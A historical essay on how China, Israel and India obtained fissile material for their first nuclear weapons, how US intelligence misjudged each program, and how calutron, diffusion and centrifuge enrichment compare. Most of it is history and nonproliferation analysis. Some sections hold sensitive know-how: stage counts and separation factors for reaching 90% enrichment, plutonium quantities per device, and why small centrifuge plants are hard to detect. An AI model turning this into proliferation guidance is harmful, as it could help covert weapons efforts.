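China's first nuclear test, on 16 October 1964, used highly enriched uranium, whereas the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all used plutonium in theirs. China had begun building plants for both materials with Soviet help. When the Soviet Union withdrew that help in August 1960, the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, in northwest China, was nearly complete, but only the concrete base of the plutonium production reactor had been built. Chinese leaders stopped work on the reactor and concentrated on Lanzhou, which made its first weapon-grade uranium in January 1964.

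### Two routes, with Soviet help

Mao Zedong and his colleagues approved a bomb program in January 1955. They planned to start with plutonium because an enrichment plant would be very expensive and use a lot of electricity. According to Zhang (2017), *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, the plan changed in April 1956, when a Chinese delegation negotiating for Soviet help in Moscow concluded that a complete nuclear industry needed enrichment. The delegates also recalled mentions of a small American plant that made about 5 kilograms of HEU a day and had cost about $500 million, a price they thought China could afford. Their request surprised the Soviet negotiators, who agreed two days later to supply gaseous diffusion equipment that the Soviet Union had just retired.

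China and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on 17 August 1956. A financial crisis then led the Chinese government to consider postponing enrichment or asking the Soviet Union to enrich uranium for China. In March 1957 it decided to go ahead with a much smaller plant. Zhang estimates the plant's design capacity at 100,000 SWU a year, less than a third of the capacity of the American plant the delegates had in mind. That would be enough for about 20 bombs a year at 5,000 SWU each, though Lanzhou did not reach this capacity until 1975.

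Soviet officials at first avoided helping with the weapon itself. The historians Shen and Xia (2012) think that Nikita Khrushchev changed this policy to repay Mao for backing him against his rivals in Moscow in June 1957. On 15 October 1957 the two governments signed a new agreement, in which the Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and the uranium gas needed to start the plant. Another agreement in September 1958 set 1959 or 1960 as the completion date for the Soviet-aided projects.

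### Lanzhou and Jiuquan

Builders started work at Lanzhou in spring 1958, on land that officials had reserved for an aircraft factory. Soviet designers began work only that April on the reactor planned for Jiuquan, in the Gobi Desert. Zhang dates the start of the reactor's construction to March 1959 in one place and March 1960 in another. The later date fits better with his statement that workers had just poured the base when the Soviet experts left.

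On 20 June 1959 Soviet leaders wrote to the Chinese that they were suspending delivery of the model bomb and its blueprints because they did not want to endanger talks on a nuclear test ban in Geneva. Shen and Xia put more weight on Khrushchev's anger at China for shelling islands held by Taiwan in 1958 without consulting him. The Soviet leaders added that the delay would do no harm, since China would need at least two years to produce fissile material and would not need the design data until then.

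This was a convenient excuse, but it relied on the same belief as Western arms control, that the production of fissile material sets the pace of a weapons program. China made its first HEU four and a half years later, so the forecast was also much too optimistic. The Chinese named their bomb project 596 after the date of the letter, June 1959.

Managers at Lanzhou now hurried to install the equipment while Soviet advisers were still there to explain it. According to *Selections From 'China Today'* (Foreign Broadcast Information Service, 1988), a partial US government translation of China's official nuclear history, workers finished the main building on 18 December 1959. The advisers judged it too dirty for the equipment and expected the cleaning to take more than a month, but more than 1,400 people cleaned it in 24 hours. The first equipment went in on 27 December. The history is a celebratory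 work and may exaggerate this story, though Zhang gives the same dates.

The last Soviet experts left Lanzhou on 3 August 1960, and by 23 August all the Soviet experts working for the Chinese nuclear industry had gone home. They took important documents and burned others. Of the 30 nuclear projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help build, nine were complete. Lanzhou had its main building and most of its equipment, but some important components had never arrived. At Jiuquan, China lacked the key parts of the reactor and had not settled on a reprocessing method.

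The ministry in charge of the program therefore suspended the reactor and put uranium first. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* dates this choice to April 1960, before the Soviet withdrawal, and also attributes it to slow progress at Jiuquan. The ministry may have preferred uranium by the spring and stopped the reactor only in August. Either way, it chose uranium because Soviet deliveries had left the enrichment plant much further along than the reactor, even though enrichment is usually considered harder than plutonium production.

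| Date | Uranium | Plutonium | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1958 | Construction begins at Lanzhou | Soviet experts begin designing the reactor | |
| June 1958 | | | Soviet specialists explain bomb design in Beijing |
| December 1959 | First equipment installed | | |
| August 1960 | Soviet experts leave | Soviet experts leave; work stops | Chinese research getting under way |
| June 1962 | | Ministry approves restart of construction | |
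| November 1962 | Last equipment installed | | |
| January 1964 | First 90% HEU | | |
| May 1964 | | | First core made |
| October 1964 | | | First test, using HEU |
| October 1966 | | Reactor starts | |
| December 1968 | | | First test using plutonium |

Suspending construction of the reactor probably did not delay the first bomb. Work stopped for about 22 months, so without the break the reactor might have started around the end of 1964, too late for the October test. China would also have needed a reprocessing plant, and it did not begin building even a pilot one until 1965. In December 1967, 14 months after it started, the reactor had reached only 3 of its designed 600 megawatts, enough to make about a kilogram of plutonium a year.

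### Finishing the plant alone

In 1961, inspectors at Lanzhou found 1,395 problems in the building and its equipment. They judged the basic design and construction sound, but Chinese factories had to develop the missing components. According to the official history, 237 factories in 44 cities gave priority to orders for the plant. China was in a severe economic crisis at the time, and some employees thought of going home to farm. Installation finished in November 1962, 27 months after the Soviet experts left.

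The plant also needed uranium hexafluoride gas, which the Soviet Union had promised to supply. In June 1960 Soviet officials refused even to provide the technology for making it. China had started building a large factory for the gas at Jiuquan, but rather than wait for it, managers set up a small pilot plant near Beijing, an approach they called "riding a donkey in search of a horse". By October 1963 the pilot plant had made 18.5 tons of gas, containing about 12.5 tons of uranium. At 232 kilograms of natural uranium per kilogram of HEU, this would yield at most about 54 kilograms of HEU, enough for two bombs by the IAEA's benchmark. The actual yield was smaller because some of the gas had to fill the enrichment plant.

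The large factory did not deliver to Lanzhou until February 1964, a month after Lanzhou had made its first HEU. Lanzhou took about nine months to make HEU after starting its first group of machines. If it had waited for the large factory, it would probably have made none before November 1964, and the test would have been delayed into 1965.

In December 1962 the central government approved a nuclear test for 1964. The Soviet start-up plan for Lanzhou would have produced HEU too late, so the plant's engineers worked out a new one. They would start the machines in nine groups but begin making HEU once the first five were running, which saved half a year. Operators started the first group in April 1963 and the fifth in December. At 11:05 a.m. on 14 January 1964 they began collecting uranium enriched to 90%. The whole plant was running by July. The planners had shortened the job they expected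 to hold up the test, much as DuPont's method recommends.

### The designers and the deadline

In 1958, Soviet specialists told Chinese scientists how an atomic bomb works. According to the Nuclear Museum, E. A. Negin, a senior Soviet weapon designer, led the delegation. Moscow allowed each specialist to discuss only the part of a 1951 Soviet bomb he had worked on, and refused to share a more advanced design. China therefore had a general explanation but no blueprints, which was less than Fuchs had given the Soviet Union. It also had no one with experience like that of the British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos.

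Chinese researchers began organized work on the bomb's main problems in 1960, borrowing a firing range from the army and instruments from other institutes. According to the official history, by the end of 1962 they broadly understood how an implosion bomb using HEU would behave and had completed the main experiments needed for a detailed design. This was more than a year before China had its first HEU, but the researchers were still some way from a design that was ready to build.

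Workers at Jiuquan made the first HEU core in May 1964, about four months after Lanzhou's first product, and a spare soon afterward. China therefore had enough material for a bomb by May, and possibly earlier. In 1971 Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, estimated that Lanzhou might have produced 136 kilograms of HEU a year at start-up. At that rate it would have made 27 kilograms by late March. The actual rate was probably lower, because part of the plant was idle until July.

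China therefore tested between five and seven months after it had enough material, a wait similar to France's and longer than Britain's. The test site may account for much of the wait. American satellite photographs from early August still showed construction at Lop Nor, in the western desert, and analysts thought the site would be ready in about two months. China tested there ten weeks after the photographs. If the site was the last thing to be ready, earlier HEU would not have brought the test forward much.

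Even so, the supply of fissile material nearly determined the test date. Under the original start-up plan, Lanzhou would have made its first HEU around July and the core would have been ready around November, at least a month after the actual test. Saving six months at Lanzhou removed that delay, so the test site or the rest of the device probably determined the date. The test came 91 months after the government confirmed the enrichment plant in March 1957, the same time France took from the vote on its five-year plan to its first test.

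### Did the Soviet withdrawal delay the bomb?

Shen and Xia conclude that the Soviet withdrawal hampered the program and may have postponed the test, but that China could not have tested in 1964 without the earlier Soviet help. According to the Publishers Weekly review of *China Builds the Bomb*, a history by John Lewis and Xue Litai, Soviet help was critical in the early stages, but the Chinese did most of the work without foreign help. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) goes further, arguing that the Sino-Soviet split put the program on a successful path that it probably would not have taken had it continued to depend on Soviet help.

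The Soviet letter of 1959 implies fissile material by mid-1961 at the earliest, so the Soviet withdrawal may have delayed Lanzhou by at most two and a half years. The delay could have been shorter, because Soviet forecasts were optimistic and the economic crisis would have slowed the work anyway. Losing blueprints, equipment and uranium gas is unlikely to have brought the first bomb forward. The argument that self-reliance helped is stronger for later work, since China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, 32 months after its first atomic test. When China's leaders decided in July 1959 to go on without Soviet help, they planned on eight years, but the first atomic test came in just over five.

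### What American analysts saw

American analysts followed the program closely but knew little about it. The CIA's *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (1962) acknowledged that they could not reconstruct it as they had comparable Soviet programs. It estimated that China might test a plutonium device in early 1963 but would more likely do so after 1963, perhaps several years later. Burr's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (2014) reports that the Air Force dissented from a similar draft in December 1962 and expected a test in 1963 or 1964.

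In 1963 analysts studying new aerial photographs identified what they believed was a small air-cooled plutonium reactor, of about 30 megawatts, at Baotou in Inner Mongolia. This was plausible because Britain and France had both made their first plutonium in air-cooled reactors. According to the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, dated 24 July 1963, the reactor might allow a test in early 1964, or in late 1964 or 1965 if China met normal difficulties. China's first test fell within that range, but only by coincidence, because the bomb contained no plutonium from Baotou.

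Baotou probably made no plutonium. *The history of fissile-material production in China* (Zhang, 2019) lists it as a fuel factory, and Zhang's 2017 report names Jiuquan as the site of China's first production reactor. American analysts still believed after the test that Baotou had a reactor. One assessment published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, credits that reactor with 10 to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year.

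The analysts found Lanzhou and recognized it as a gaseous diffusion plant, but they badly misjudged its progress. They thought the building was large enough to make only low-enriched uranium and that weapon-grade uranium would need at least twice the floor space. They also saw that only two of a probable 38 transformers were in place. They estimated that the plant would first produce weapon-grade uranium in 1966 at the earliest, and more likely in 1968 or 1969. In fact, operators had started the first machines three months before this estimate, and they made weapon-grade uranium less than six months after it.

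The next estimate was less accurate, although the analysts had better evidence. By August 1964 they were sure that Lop Nor was a test site and could be ready in about two months. But the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated 26 August, calculated that Baotou had probably started no earlier than late 1963 and that a bomb would take at least 18 months from then, so the first test would come in mid-1965 at the earliest unless China had another source of material. The analysts called it "incongruous" to prepare a test site without a device nearly ready, and explained this by uneven progress within the program. On balance, they expected no test before the end of the year, but China tested a bomb seven weeks after the estimate.

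American analysts estimated the date of China's first test from its supply of fissile material, as they had for the Soviet Union, but this time they picked the wrong material and the wrong plant. All four earlier nuclear powers had begun with plutonium, so the analysts expected China to do the same. The evidence from Lop Nor should have made them doubt their view of Lanzhou, but it led them to consider an undiscovered reactor instead. In September the Soviet ambassador in Washington said that China could test at almost any time. CIA analysts still expected a test after 1964, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced on 29 September that one might come soon.

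The Air Force analyzed debris from the test and found that the bomb had used HEU, which startled officials in Washington. In early November, State Department analysts still could not explain where the uranium came from, because they thought Lanzhou had not been running long enough to produce it and could not imagine the Soviet Union supplying it. Burr notes that China also had a gas centrifuge program by then, though its contribution is unclear. On 24 November, the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that the uranium had come from Lanzhou.

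The error could have had serious consequences, because the US government had considered attacking the Chinese plants. In June 1963 William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, told President John Kennedy that if Moscow cooperated, the problem could be handled "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack in April 1964, partly because American intelligence was so poor that bombers might miss important plants and China might test a bomb anyway. By then Lanzhou had been making weapon-grade uranium for three months.

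## Israel and India: reactors supplied from abroad

Israel's and India's foreign suppliers stayed until the reactors were finished, whereas China's Soviet suppliers left before its reactor had risen above its concrete base. India's Canadian-supplied reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, started in July 1960, and Israel's French-supplied reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, started around the end of 1963. Both ran on natural uranium and used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to slow the neutrons, so neither country needed an enrichment plant. Israel reportedly assembled its first devices about a year after it began separating plutonium, while India tested a device in 1974, ten years after it began separation.

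### Dimona's suppliers

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and some steps in its program are much better documented than others.

| Step | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy water from Norway | 1959 | American memorandum written that June |
| Extra heavy water from France | 1960 | A journalist's book; no official record |
| Uranium from Argentina | from 1963 | American, British and Argentine documents |
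| Reactor starts | about December 1963 | Western documents from early 1964 |
| Reprocessing plant finished | about 1965 | French sources speaking two decades later |
| Plutonium separation begins | 1966 | The same French sources |
| First devices | May–June 1967 | Testimony of two participants |

Israel and France secretly signed their agreement in 1957. The text referred to peaceful uses, but Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, prime minister for part of that year, understood it as French help toward an Israeli deterrent, according to the National Security Archive's *The Israel-Argentina Yellowcake Connection* (2013). Hogan's *Democracy, Duplicity and Dimona* (2010) dates the start of construction to late 1957 or early 1958. As many as 2,500 French people may have lived at Dimona by the end of the decade. Seymour Hersh, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, reported that they had to send their letters home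 through a false address in Latin America.

*Heavy Water Cheaters* (Foreign Policy, 1987) estimates that the reactor needed about 18 tons of heavy water to start at its rated power of 24 megawatts. Israel could make only laboratory amounts, so it bought 20 tons from Norway. JTA's *Reports of 1950s Israeli nuke deal prove tricky for British government* describes how the Norwegian company Noratom, which had already sold this water to Britain, bought it back and shipped it to Israel from a British port in two 10-ton loads. When Israel later asked for five more tons, British officials refused.

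*Conversation of June 5, 1959*, a memorandum by William Fullerton of the US Atomic Energy Commission, records a Norwegian official's explanation of the heavy water sale to Israel. According to the Wilson Center's copy, a secret agreement gave Norway the right to inspect, and shipping from Britain meant that Norway did not have to issue an export license. Foreign Policy later reported that Israel's supporters in Norway quietly got a license approved, but the memorandum is better evidence because Fullerton wrote it within days of the conversation. Norway used its inspection right once, in 1961, when a former defense minister on a private visit took two samples. The reactor was then two years from completion, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Film shows how Israel got heavy water from Norway*.

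The United States sent another 3.9 tons of heavy water in 1963. The French journalist Pierre Péan wrote that France had also secretly flown a few tons to Israel in 1960. Unnamed French sources called his account almost entirely correct, but neither American nor Norwegian records show such a transfer. Foreign Policy finds the transfer plausible mainly by inference from ordinary commercial practice, since a country that sells a heavy-water reactor normally supplies the heavy water too.

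Uranium nearly became a bottleneck. France supplied it at first, but cut Israel off in the spring of 1963 because Israel would not promise to buy only from France. A French official told American diplomats that Dimona could run for only a few weeks without a new supply. France also bought up uranium from Gabon, its former colony, to keep Israel from getting it.

Israel then turned to Argentina, which agreed to sell it 80 to 100 tons of uranium concentrate with no effective inspections. Canadian intelligence discovered the deal in spring 1964. American and British officials doubted the report until September, when the US Embassy in Argentina (1964) confirmed a sale of 100 tons over three years. The Canadian analyst Jacob Koop estimated that Dimona would need 16 to 20 tons of uranium a year to make weapon-grade plutonium steadily. A hundred tons of concentrate contains about 85 tons of uranium,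 enough to run Dimona at that rate for four or five years.

### The hidden reprocessing plant

Israel bought its reprocessing plant separately, from the French company Saint-Gobain. President de Gaulle ended the French government's part in Dimona in 1960, but the company kept working. The underground plant was the last part of the complex to be finished, in about 1965, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020).

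The public learned of the plant in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, gave photographs to the London *Sunday Times*. Francis Perrin, the scientific head of the French atomic energy commission in the 1950s and 1960s, then confirmed that France had helped to build it and said that the two countries had cooperated on weapon design. Israeli papers accidentally made public show that Prime Minister Levi Eshkol worried that American inspectors might find the plant during construction.

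American scientists visited Dimona about once a year from 1961 to 1969 and never found the separation plant. After the January 1964 visit, they estimated that Israel would need two or three years to build a separation plant and a device once it decided to. By the 1965 visit the plant was finished or nearly finished, but the team saw "no near term possibility" of a weapons program, according to the National Security Archive's copy of the team's report.

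American analysts could have avoided this mistake. In December 1960 a joint committee of American intelligence agencies had written that the project included a plutonium separation plant, as Burr and Cohen report in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (2024). In later estimates, analysts assumed that Israel had not yet decided whether to build the plant. They estimated the date of the first bomb from the supply of fissile material, as they had for the Soviet Union and China. This time they had access to the site, but they relied too much on what their hosts chose to show them.

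In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence bureau reported that sources in Tel Aviv believed Israel had a separation plant or was about to finish one, and could assemble weapons in six to eight weeks. The bureau's head doubted the claim about assembly. About twelve weeks later, as war with Egypt approached, Israel assembled its first two or three devices, according to Cohen and Burr's *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (2025).

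The main witness is General Yitzhak Ya'akov, who ran the army's weapons research and described a plan to explode one device as a warning. Avner Cohen interviewed him in 1999, and the Wilson Center published the testimony after Ya'akov's death (*Interview with Yitzhak 'Ya'tza' Ya'akov by Avner Cohen*, 2017). Elie Geisler later said that he had guarded a plutonium core during the war, according to The Times of Israel's *'I'd stand in this small room, stare at the object with awe'*. The Jerusalem Post's *Flouting the nuclear taboo* objects that the plan lasted only about a day and never became feasible, which casts doubt on the plan more than on the devices.

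The reactor's output gives an independent check on the number of devices. American agencies calculated in 1964 that Dimona could make 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium in two years. At that rate, it would have made 9 to 18 kilograms in the three years to January 1967. Two devices with as much plutonium as Trinity would need 12 kilograms and three would need 18, so two is plausible and three is possible only at the top of that range. Foreign Policy gives a higher output of about 8 kilograms a year at the rated power, or 24 kilograms in three years, which is enough for three devices.

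If these dates are right, Israel fits the claim that fissile material sets the pace. The plant that separated the plutonium was the last part of Dimona to be finished, and the devices followed no more than about 17 months later. Since Israel had little plutonium in early 1966, the time between having enough of it and assembling the devices was probably much shorter. But the approaching war prompted the assembly, and without it the government might have left the parts unassembled.

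### CIRUS and Trombay

India acquired its reactor with much less secrecy. In April 1956 Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran the Indian atomic energy program, secured a 40-megawatt research reactor from Canada as development aid. The United States supplied the heavy water, and the last two letters of the reactor's name, CIRUS, stand for the United States. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 10 July 1960, according to Deccan Herald's *50-yr research nuke reactor*.

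India promised Canada that it would use CIRUS only for peaceful purposes. This promise was the main control, because the IAEA did not yet have an inspection system when the two countries made the agreement. According to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*, India had been making uranium metal at Trombay since 1959 and had replaced the Canadian fuel with its own by mid-1964. This weakened the promise further. Bhabha argued that Canada's conditions no longer covered the fuel and that the United States had sold the heavy water without controls. *Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar 2022), a history based on Indian, French and American archives, describes how Bhabha bought from several countries so that no single supplier could restrict him.

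India built the reprocessing plant itself, using American designs that Bhabha bought from Vitro International in 1959. Vitro's parent company had worked on a reprocessing plant at Hanford. The sale was legal and caused no controversy. Indian engineers adapted the designs, finished the plant in February 1964, a year earlier than the government had expected, and processed the first radioactive fuel in May. The plant took about five years, half the average in the figures Sagan reproduced. The plant was not subject to inspection because India had built it.

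American analysts noticed that CIRUS's operators were changing its fuel every six months, which was too often for ordinary research but suited to making weapon-grade plutonium. By the spring of 1964, India had paid most of the capital costs of a small weapons program. CNDP's *Inaccessible archive* (2022) confirms that CIRUS and the reprocessing plant supplied the plutonium for the 1974 test.

### Ten years between plutonium and test

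China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Eight days later Bhabha said on the radio that 50 atomic bombs would cost India about $21 million. He also claimed that India could explode a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to do so. That timeline was almost certainly too optimistic, since India had no trained weapon team and American officials had estimated in 1963 that if India decided in 1964, it would have a device in 1969 or 1970.

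Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a bomb on moral and economic grounds, despite opposition from many members of his own party. In November 1964 he gave way a little and told parliament that India should develop nuclear devices for peaceful purposes. The idea came from an American program that studied explosions for mining and digging harbors. The CIA saw this as a compromise that kept India's public position against a bomb while letting supporters develop the technology without delay. Shastri and Bhabha died in January 1966, and Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, was much less interested in explosives.

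Scientists at Trombay began a larger effort in late 1967. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's First Bomb* (2001), the American scholar George Perkovich concluded that the scientists acted on their own initiative, but the Indian journalist Raj Chengappa wrote that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the work and told Sarabhai not to interfere.

If Gandhi gave a firm order in 1967, India took six and a half years to carry it out, and the plutonium supply and the device must account for most of the delay. If the scientists were acting alone, the government let most of those years pass without deciding to build anything. Perkovich's version fits the later record better. The team never had more than about 75 scientists, and Gandhi still seemed undecided about a test in early 1972. Chengappa could be right that she approved research in 1967, but approving research falls far short of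 ordering a bomb. Sarkar found no written record even of the 1972 decision, so the documents cannot settle the matter.

Plutonium was also scarcer than the reactor's size suggests. At one gram per megawatt per day, CIRUS could have made more than 14 kilograms a year at full power, or well over 100 kilograms during the 1960s. But in 1970 India had only just separated the 18 kilograms it needed for Purnima, a small experimental reactor, so either CIRUS ran far below full power or the Trombay plant processed little of its fuel. Separating 18 kilograms over six years is about 3 kilograms a year. At that rate, held steady, India would have had enough for one device seven or eight years before the test, reaching the 6 kilograms used at Trinity by mid-1966 and the IAEA's 8 kilograms by early 1967.

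Until 1970, India's scientists did not have enough plutonium for both the Purnima reactor and a bomb. They chose the reactor because its results would improve their calculations, although its fuel would have made three bombs of the type used on Nagasaki. The shortage held the program back mainly because the government had not asked for a device soon. A government in a hurry could have used the first 6 or 8 kilograms in a bomb and accepted more risk of failure, as the Soviet Union and Britain had done with their first plutonium.

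The device took time as well. The Indian team had no veterans of Los Alamos and, unlike the Soviet designers, no stolen plans. In 1970 it brought in military laboratories to work on the non-nuclear parts. The small group completed the basic design by the beginning of 1972, after four years of work. It did much of this work before any plutonium was available for experiments. Purnima started on 18 May 1972, exactly two years before the test.

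India defeated Pakistan in December 1971, and Sarabhai died at the end of that month. His successor, Homi Sethna, strongly favored a test. On 7 September 1972, Gandhi visited Trombay, saw a wooden model of the device and told the scientists to build it and prepare a test, but not to explode it without her approval. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives this date, and Sarkar puts the decision in the same season.

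### The last twenty months

Twenty months passed between Gandhi's go-ahead and the explosion, close to the 22 months France needed after Gaillard's order of April 1958. At the start of this period India again ran short of plutonium. The Trombay plant had broken down, and the managers shut down Purnima to save its plutonium. They also began planning Dhruva, a larger reactor that India would design and build itself.

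They scheduled the test for February 1974, when the desert would be cooler. Army engineers, who at first resisted the job, began digging the shaft at Pokhran in Rajasthan in October 1973. A well collapsed in November and killed one person, and in January the engineers struck water and had to start again elsewhere. One small component of the device was not ready until early May, after the plutonium, so the test would probably have missed February even with a dry shaft.

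India exploded the device on 18 May 1974 and called the test a peaceful experiment. Raja Ramanna, who had led the scientists, admitted in 1997 that the peaceful purpose was a cover for developing a weapon.

The American ambassador, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, attributed the timing to Gandhi's domestic troubles, especially a threatened railway strike that spring. Sarkar considers this incomplete, and the schedule supports her, since Gandhi had approved the preparations in 1972 and the original date fell months before the strike. Domestic politics may have made Gandhi more willing to give final approval, but it cannot explain most of the ten years.

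### How many years the suppliers saved

India built its 1974 device itself and supplied the labor at Trombay, but the plutonium came from a Canadian reactor filled with American heavy water, and the plant that extracted it followed American drawings. The Indian ambassador in Washington was therefore only partly right when he said that year that India had used entirely its own technology, material and personnel.

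Other countries' reactors give a rough idea of the time saved. The table counts from the agreement or approval to the first chain reaction.

| Reactor | Built by | Power (megawatts) | Start of project | Started | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRUS, India | Canada | 40 | April 1956 | July 1960 | 4¼ |
| Dimona, Israel | France | 24 | 1957 | about December 1963 | about 6 |
| First Windscale pile | Britain | 100–180 | December 1945 | October 1950 | nearly 5 |
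| G1, Marcoule | France | 40 | July 1952 | January 1956 | 3½ |
| Dhruva, India | India | 100 | about 1973 | 1985 | about 12 |

Britain and France built their own reactors about as quickly as Canada and France supplied reactors to India and Israel. Foreign supply therefore saves little time for an industrial country with experienced reactor scientists. India and Israel were not such countries in the 1950s, so the better comparison is Dhruva, a reactor India later built itself.

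If India had taken as long to build its first production reactor as it took to build Dhruva, the reactor would have started in about 1968, eight years after CIRUS. Eight years is probably the upper end of the delay, because Dhruva was more than twice as powerful as CIRUS and India built it partly under tighter export controls. The lower end is perhaps two or three years, since India's first heavy water plant began production only in 1962.

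The bomb would have been delayed less than the reactor. Fuel from CIRUS had to wait until 1964 for the reprocessing plant, so four of the reactor's eight years of delay would not have held up the plutonium. A reactor started in 1968 might have supplied its first separated plutonium in 1969 or 1970, about five years late. For part of that time, the government did not want a device anyway.

By the same method, Israel would have had a reactor around 1970 without foreign help, instead of in 1963, so the help saved six or seven years. Israel would also have had to make its own heavy water and design a reprocessing plant, so the total could easily be larger. This estimate is a guess, since Israel never built such a reactor by itself. Israel had less left to do at home than India did. It had to find uranium after the French cutoff, run the plants, turn the plutonium into metal and build the devices,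 possibly with French design information. India had to make its own fuel, build its own reprocessing plant and develop the device without foreign advice. Reprocessing was the largest of these tasks, and without it CIRUS would have given India no plutonium for a bomb.

### Tighter controls after 1974

India's purchases exposed large gaps in the rules. Exporting countries in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, had set up the Zangger Committee to agree on a list of items they would sell only under inspection. The list covered heavy water but not the plants that make it. In 1972 and 1973 India ordered four heavy water plants from companies in France, Switzerland and West Germany. France had not signed the treaty, and Switzerland and West Germany had signed but not yet ratified it. In June 1973 Canada told Gandhi that it would supply no more power reactor technology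 because India would not accept new inspections.

Within weeks of the explosion, the Nixon administration decided to consult the other suppliers. Talks began in London in early 1975 and led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls. Members did not have to belong to the treaty, so France could take part. Reprocessing drawings became harder to buy than they had been for Bhabha in 1959, and Pakistan, which had begun its weapons program in January 1972, soon faced the stricter rules.

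## Enrichment methods from the calutron to the gas centrifuge

A country that could no longer buy a reactor or a reprocessing plant could still try to enrich uranium. For the first two decades of the nuclear age, that meant building a plant like K-25 or Lanzhou, which few governments could afford and foreign analysts could photograph from the air. By the 1960s, engineers in several countries had gas centrifuges that could do the same work in an ordinary-looking building.

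### How the three methods work

A calutron turns a uranium compound into charged particles and sends them through a magnetic field inside a large vacuum tank. The field bends the path of uranium-235 more tightly than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. The Chemical Engineer's *History of Nuclear Engineering Part 2* describes the calutron as a giant mass spectrometer, an instrument that weighs atoms. One pass separates the isotopes well, but each tank handles very little uranium, so Y-12 needed a great many tanks.

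In gaseous diffusion, compressors push uranium gas against a barrier full of microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 move slightly faster, so they pass through slightly more often, and the gas on the far side is very slightly richer in uranium-235. A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins at very high speed, which presses the heavier molecules toward the wall and leaves the gas nearer the center richer in uranium-235.

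The separation factor measures how well one stage separates the two isotopes. It is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched gas, divided by the same ratio in the depleted gas. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives 1.2 to 1.5 for a centrifuge and at most 1.004 for diffusion.

Small differences in how much each stage enriches the uranium matter greatly because the gains multiply. Natural uranium has one atom of uranium-235 for about every 140 of uranium-238, and 90% HEU has nine for every one, so the ratio must rise about 1,250-fold. Multiplying by 1.004 at each stage takes nearly 1,800 stages, while multiplying by 1.2 takes 39 and by 1.5 only 18. Real plants need more stages than this calculation gives, and Wood and colleagues put the number at 30 to 40 for early centrifuges.

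| | Calutron | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation factor per stage | about 19 (from Y-12's first product, at 12%) | at most 1.004 | 1.2–1.5 |
| Stages from natural uranium to 90% | 2 | at least 1,800 | 30–40 |
| Electricity per square meter of floor | | 10,000 watts | about 160 watts |
| Example | Y-12, 1944 | K-25, 1945 | a plant for one bomb a year |
| Size of the example | almost 15,000 tons of silver in its magnets | 44 acres under one roof | a high-school cafeteria |
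| Visibility | large plant | large, hot plant with a huge power supply | looks like other industrial buildings |

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a comparison of K-25 with later centrifuge plants by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT. K-25 employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough HEU for one bomb a year and ran on a single diesel generator. In 2014 he put the cost of such a plant at as little as $20 million.

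The comparison is a little unfair because the Army built K-25 to supply many bombs. But diffusion plants are hard to shrink. Even one making very little HEU needs well over a thousand stages in a row, each with its own compressor. A centrifuge plant can be small because it needs only a short chain of stages.

Centrifuge plants are also hard to find. They use 160 watts per square meter, similar to businesses such as restaurant kitchens, so infrared cameras cannot pick them out. Wood and colleagues estimate that a secret plant to finish enriching reactor-grade uranium could fit in 500 square meters, which at that rate would use about 80 kilowatts. The machines run below atmospheric pressure and leak very little gas, so inspectors can detect leaks only within a few kilometers and would already have to know roughly where the plant was.

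### How the Manhattan Project lost the centrifuge

The British scientists Frederick Lindemann and Francis Aston suggested separating isotopes by centrifuge in 1919. Researchers in three countries tried for more than a decade and failed. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia separated the isotopes of chlorine in 1934. In 1941 the American bomb project gave centrifuges nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion.

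Beams's centrifuges kept breaking down. In November 1942, Groves and his advisers left them out of the plans for full-scale plants. Some research probably continued after that decision, since Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, dates the end of the work to 1944.

Kemp's 2012 article *The End of Manhattan*, which Wellerstein reviews, argues that the technology of the day could have produced a good centrifuge. The solutions that later made it reliable were mostly engineering ideas from around 1900. The project's managers gave each method of making fissile material to a single laboratory, usually under a single scientist, so when Beams went in the wrong direction, no one else was working on the problem. If Kemp is right, K-25 was as large and expensive as it was partly because of who happened to be assigned the centrifuge. But he is judging with hindsight, and Groves had good reason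 in 1942 to choose methods that seemed less likely to break down.

The solution came from the Soviet Union, where the physicist Max Steenbeck led a small centrifuge group that included Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war. An early American source on this work, a returned prisoner named Kaiblinger, reported that one of the Germans there doubted industry would ever use centrifuges. But by the 1950s the group had a short, simple machine that ran reliably. The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956, and American intelligence officers soon found him.

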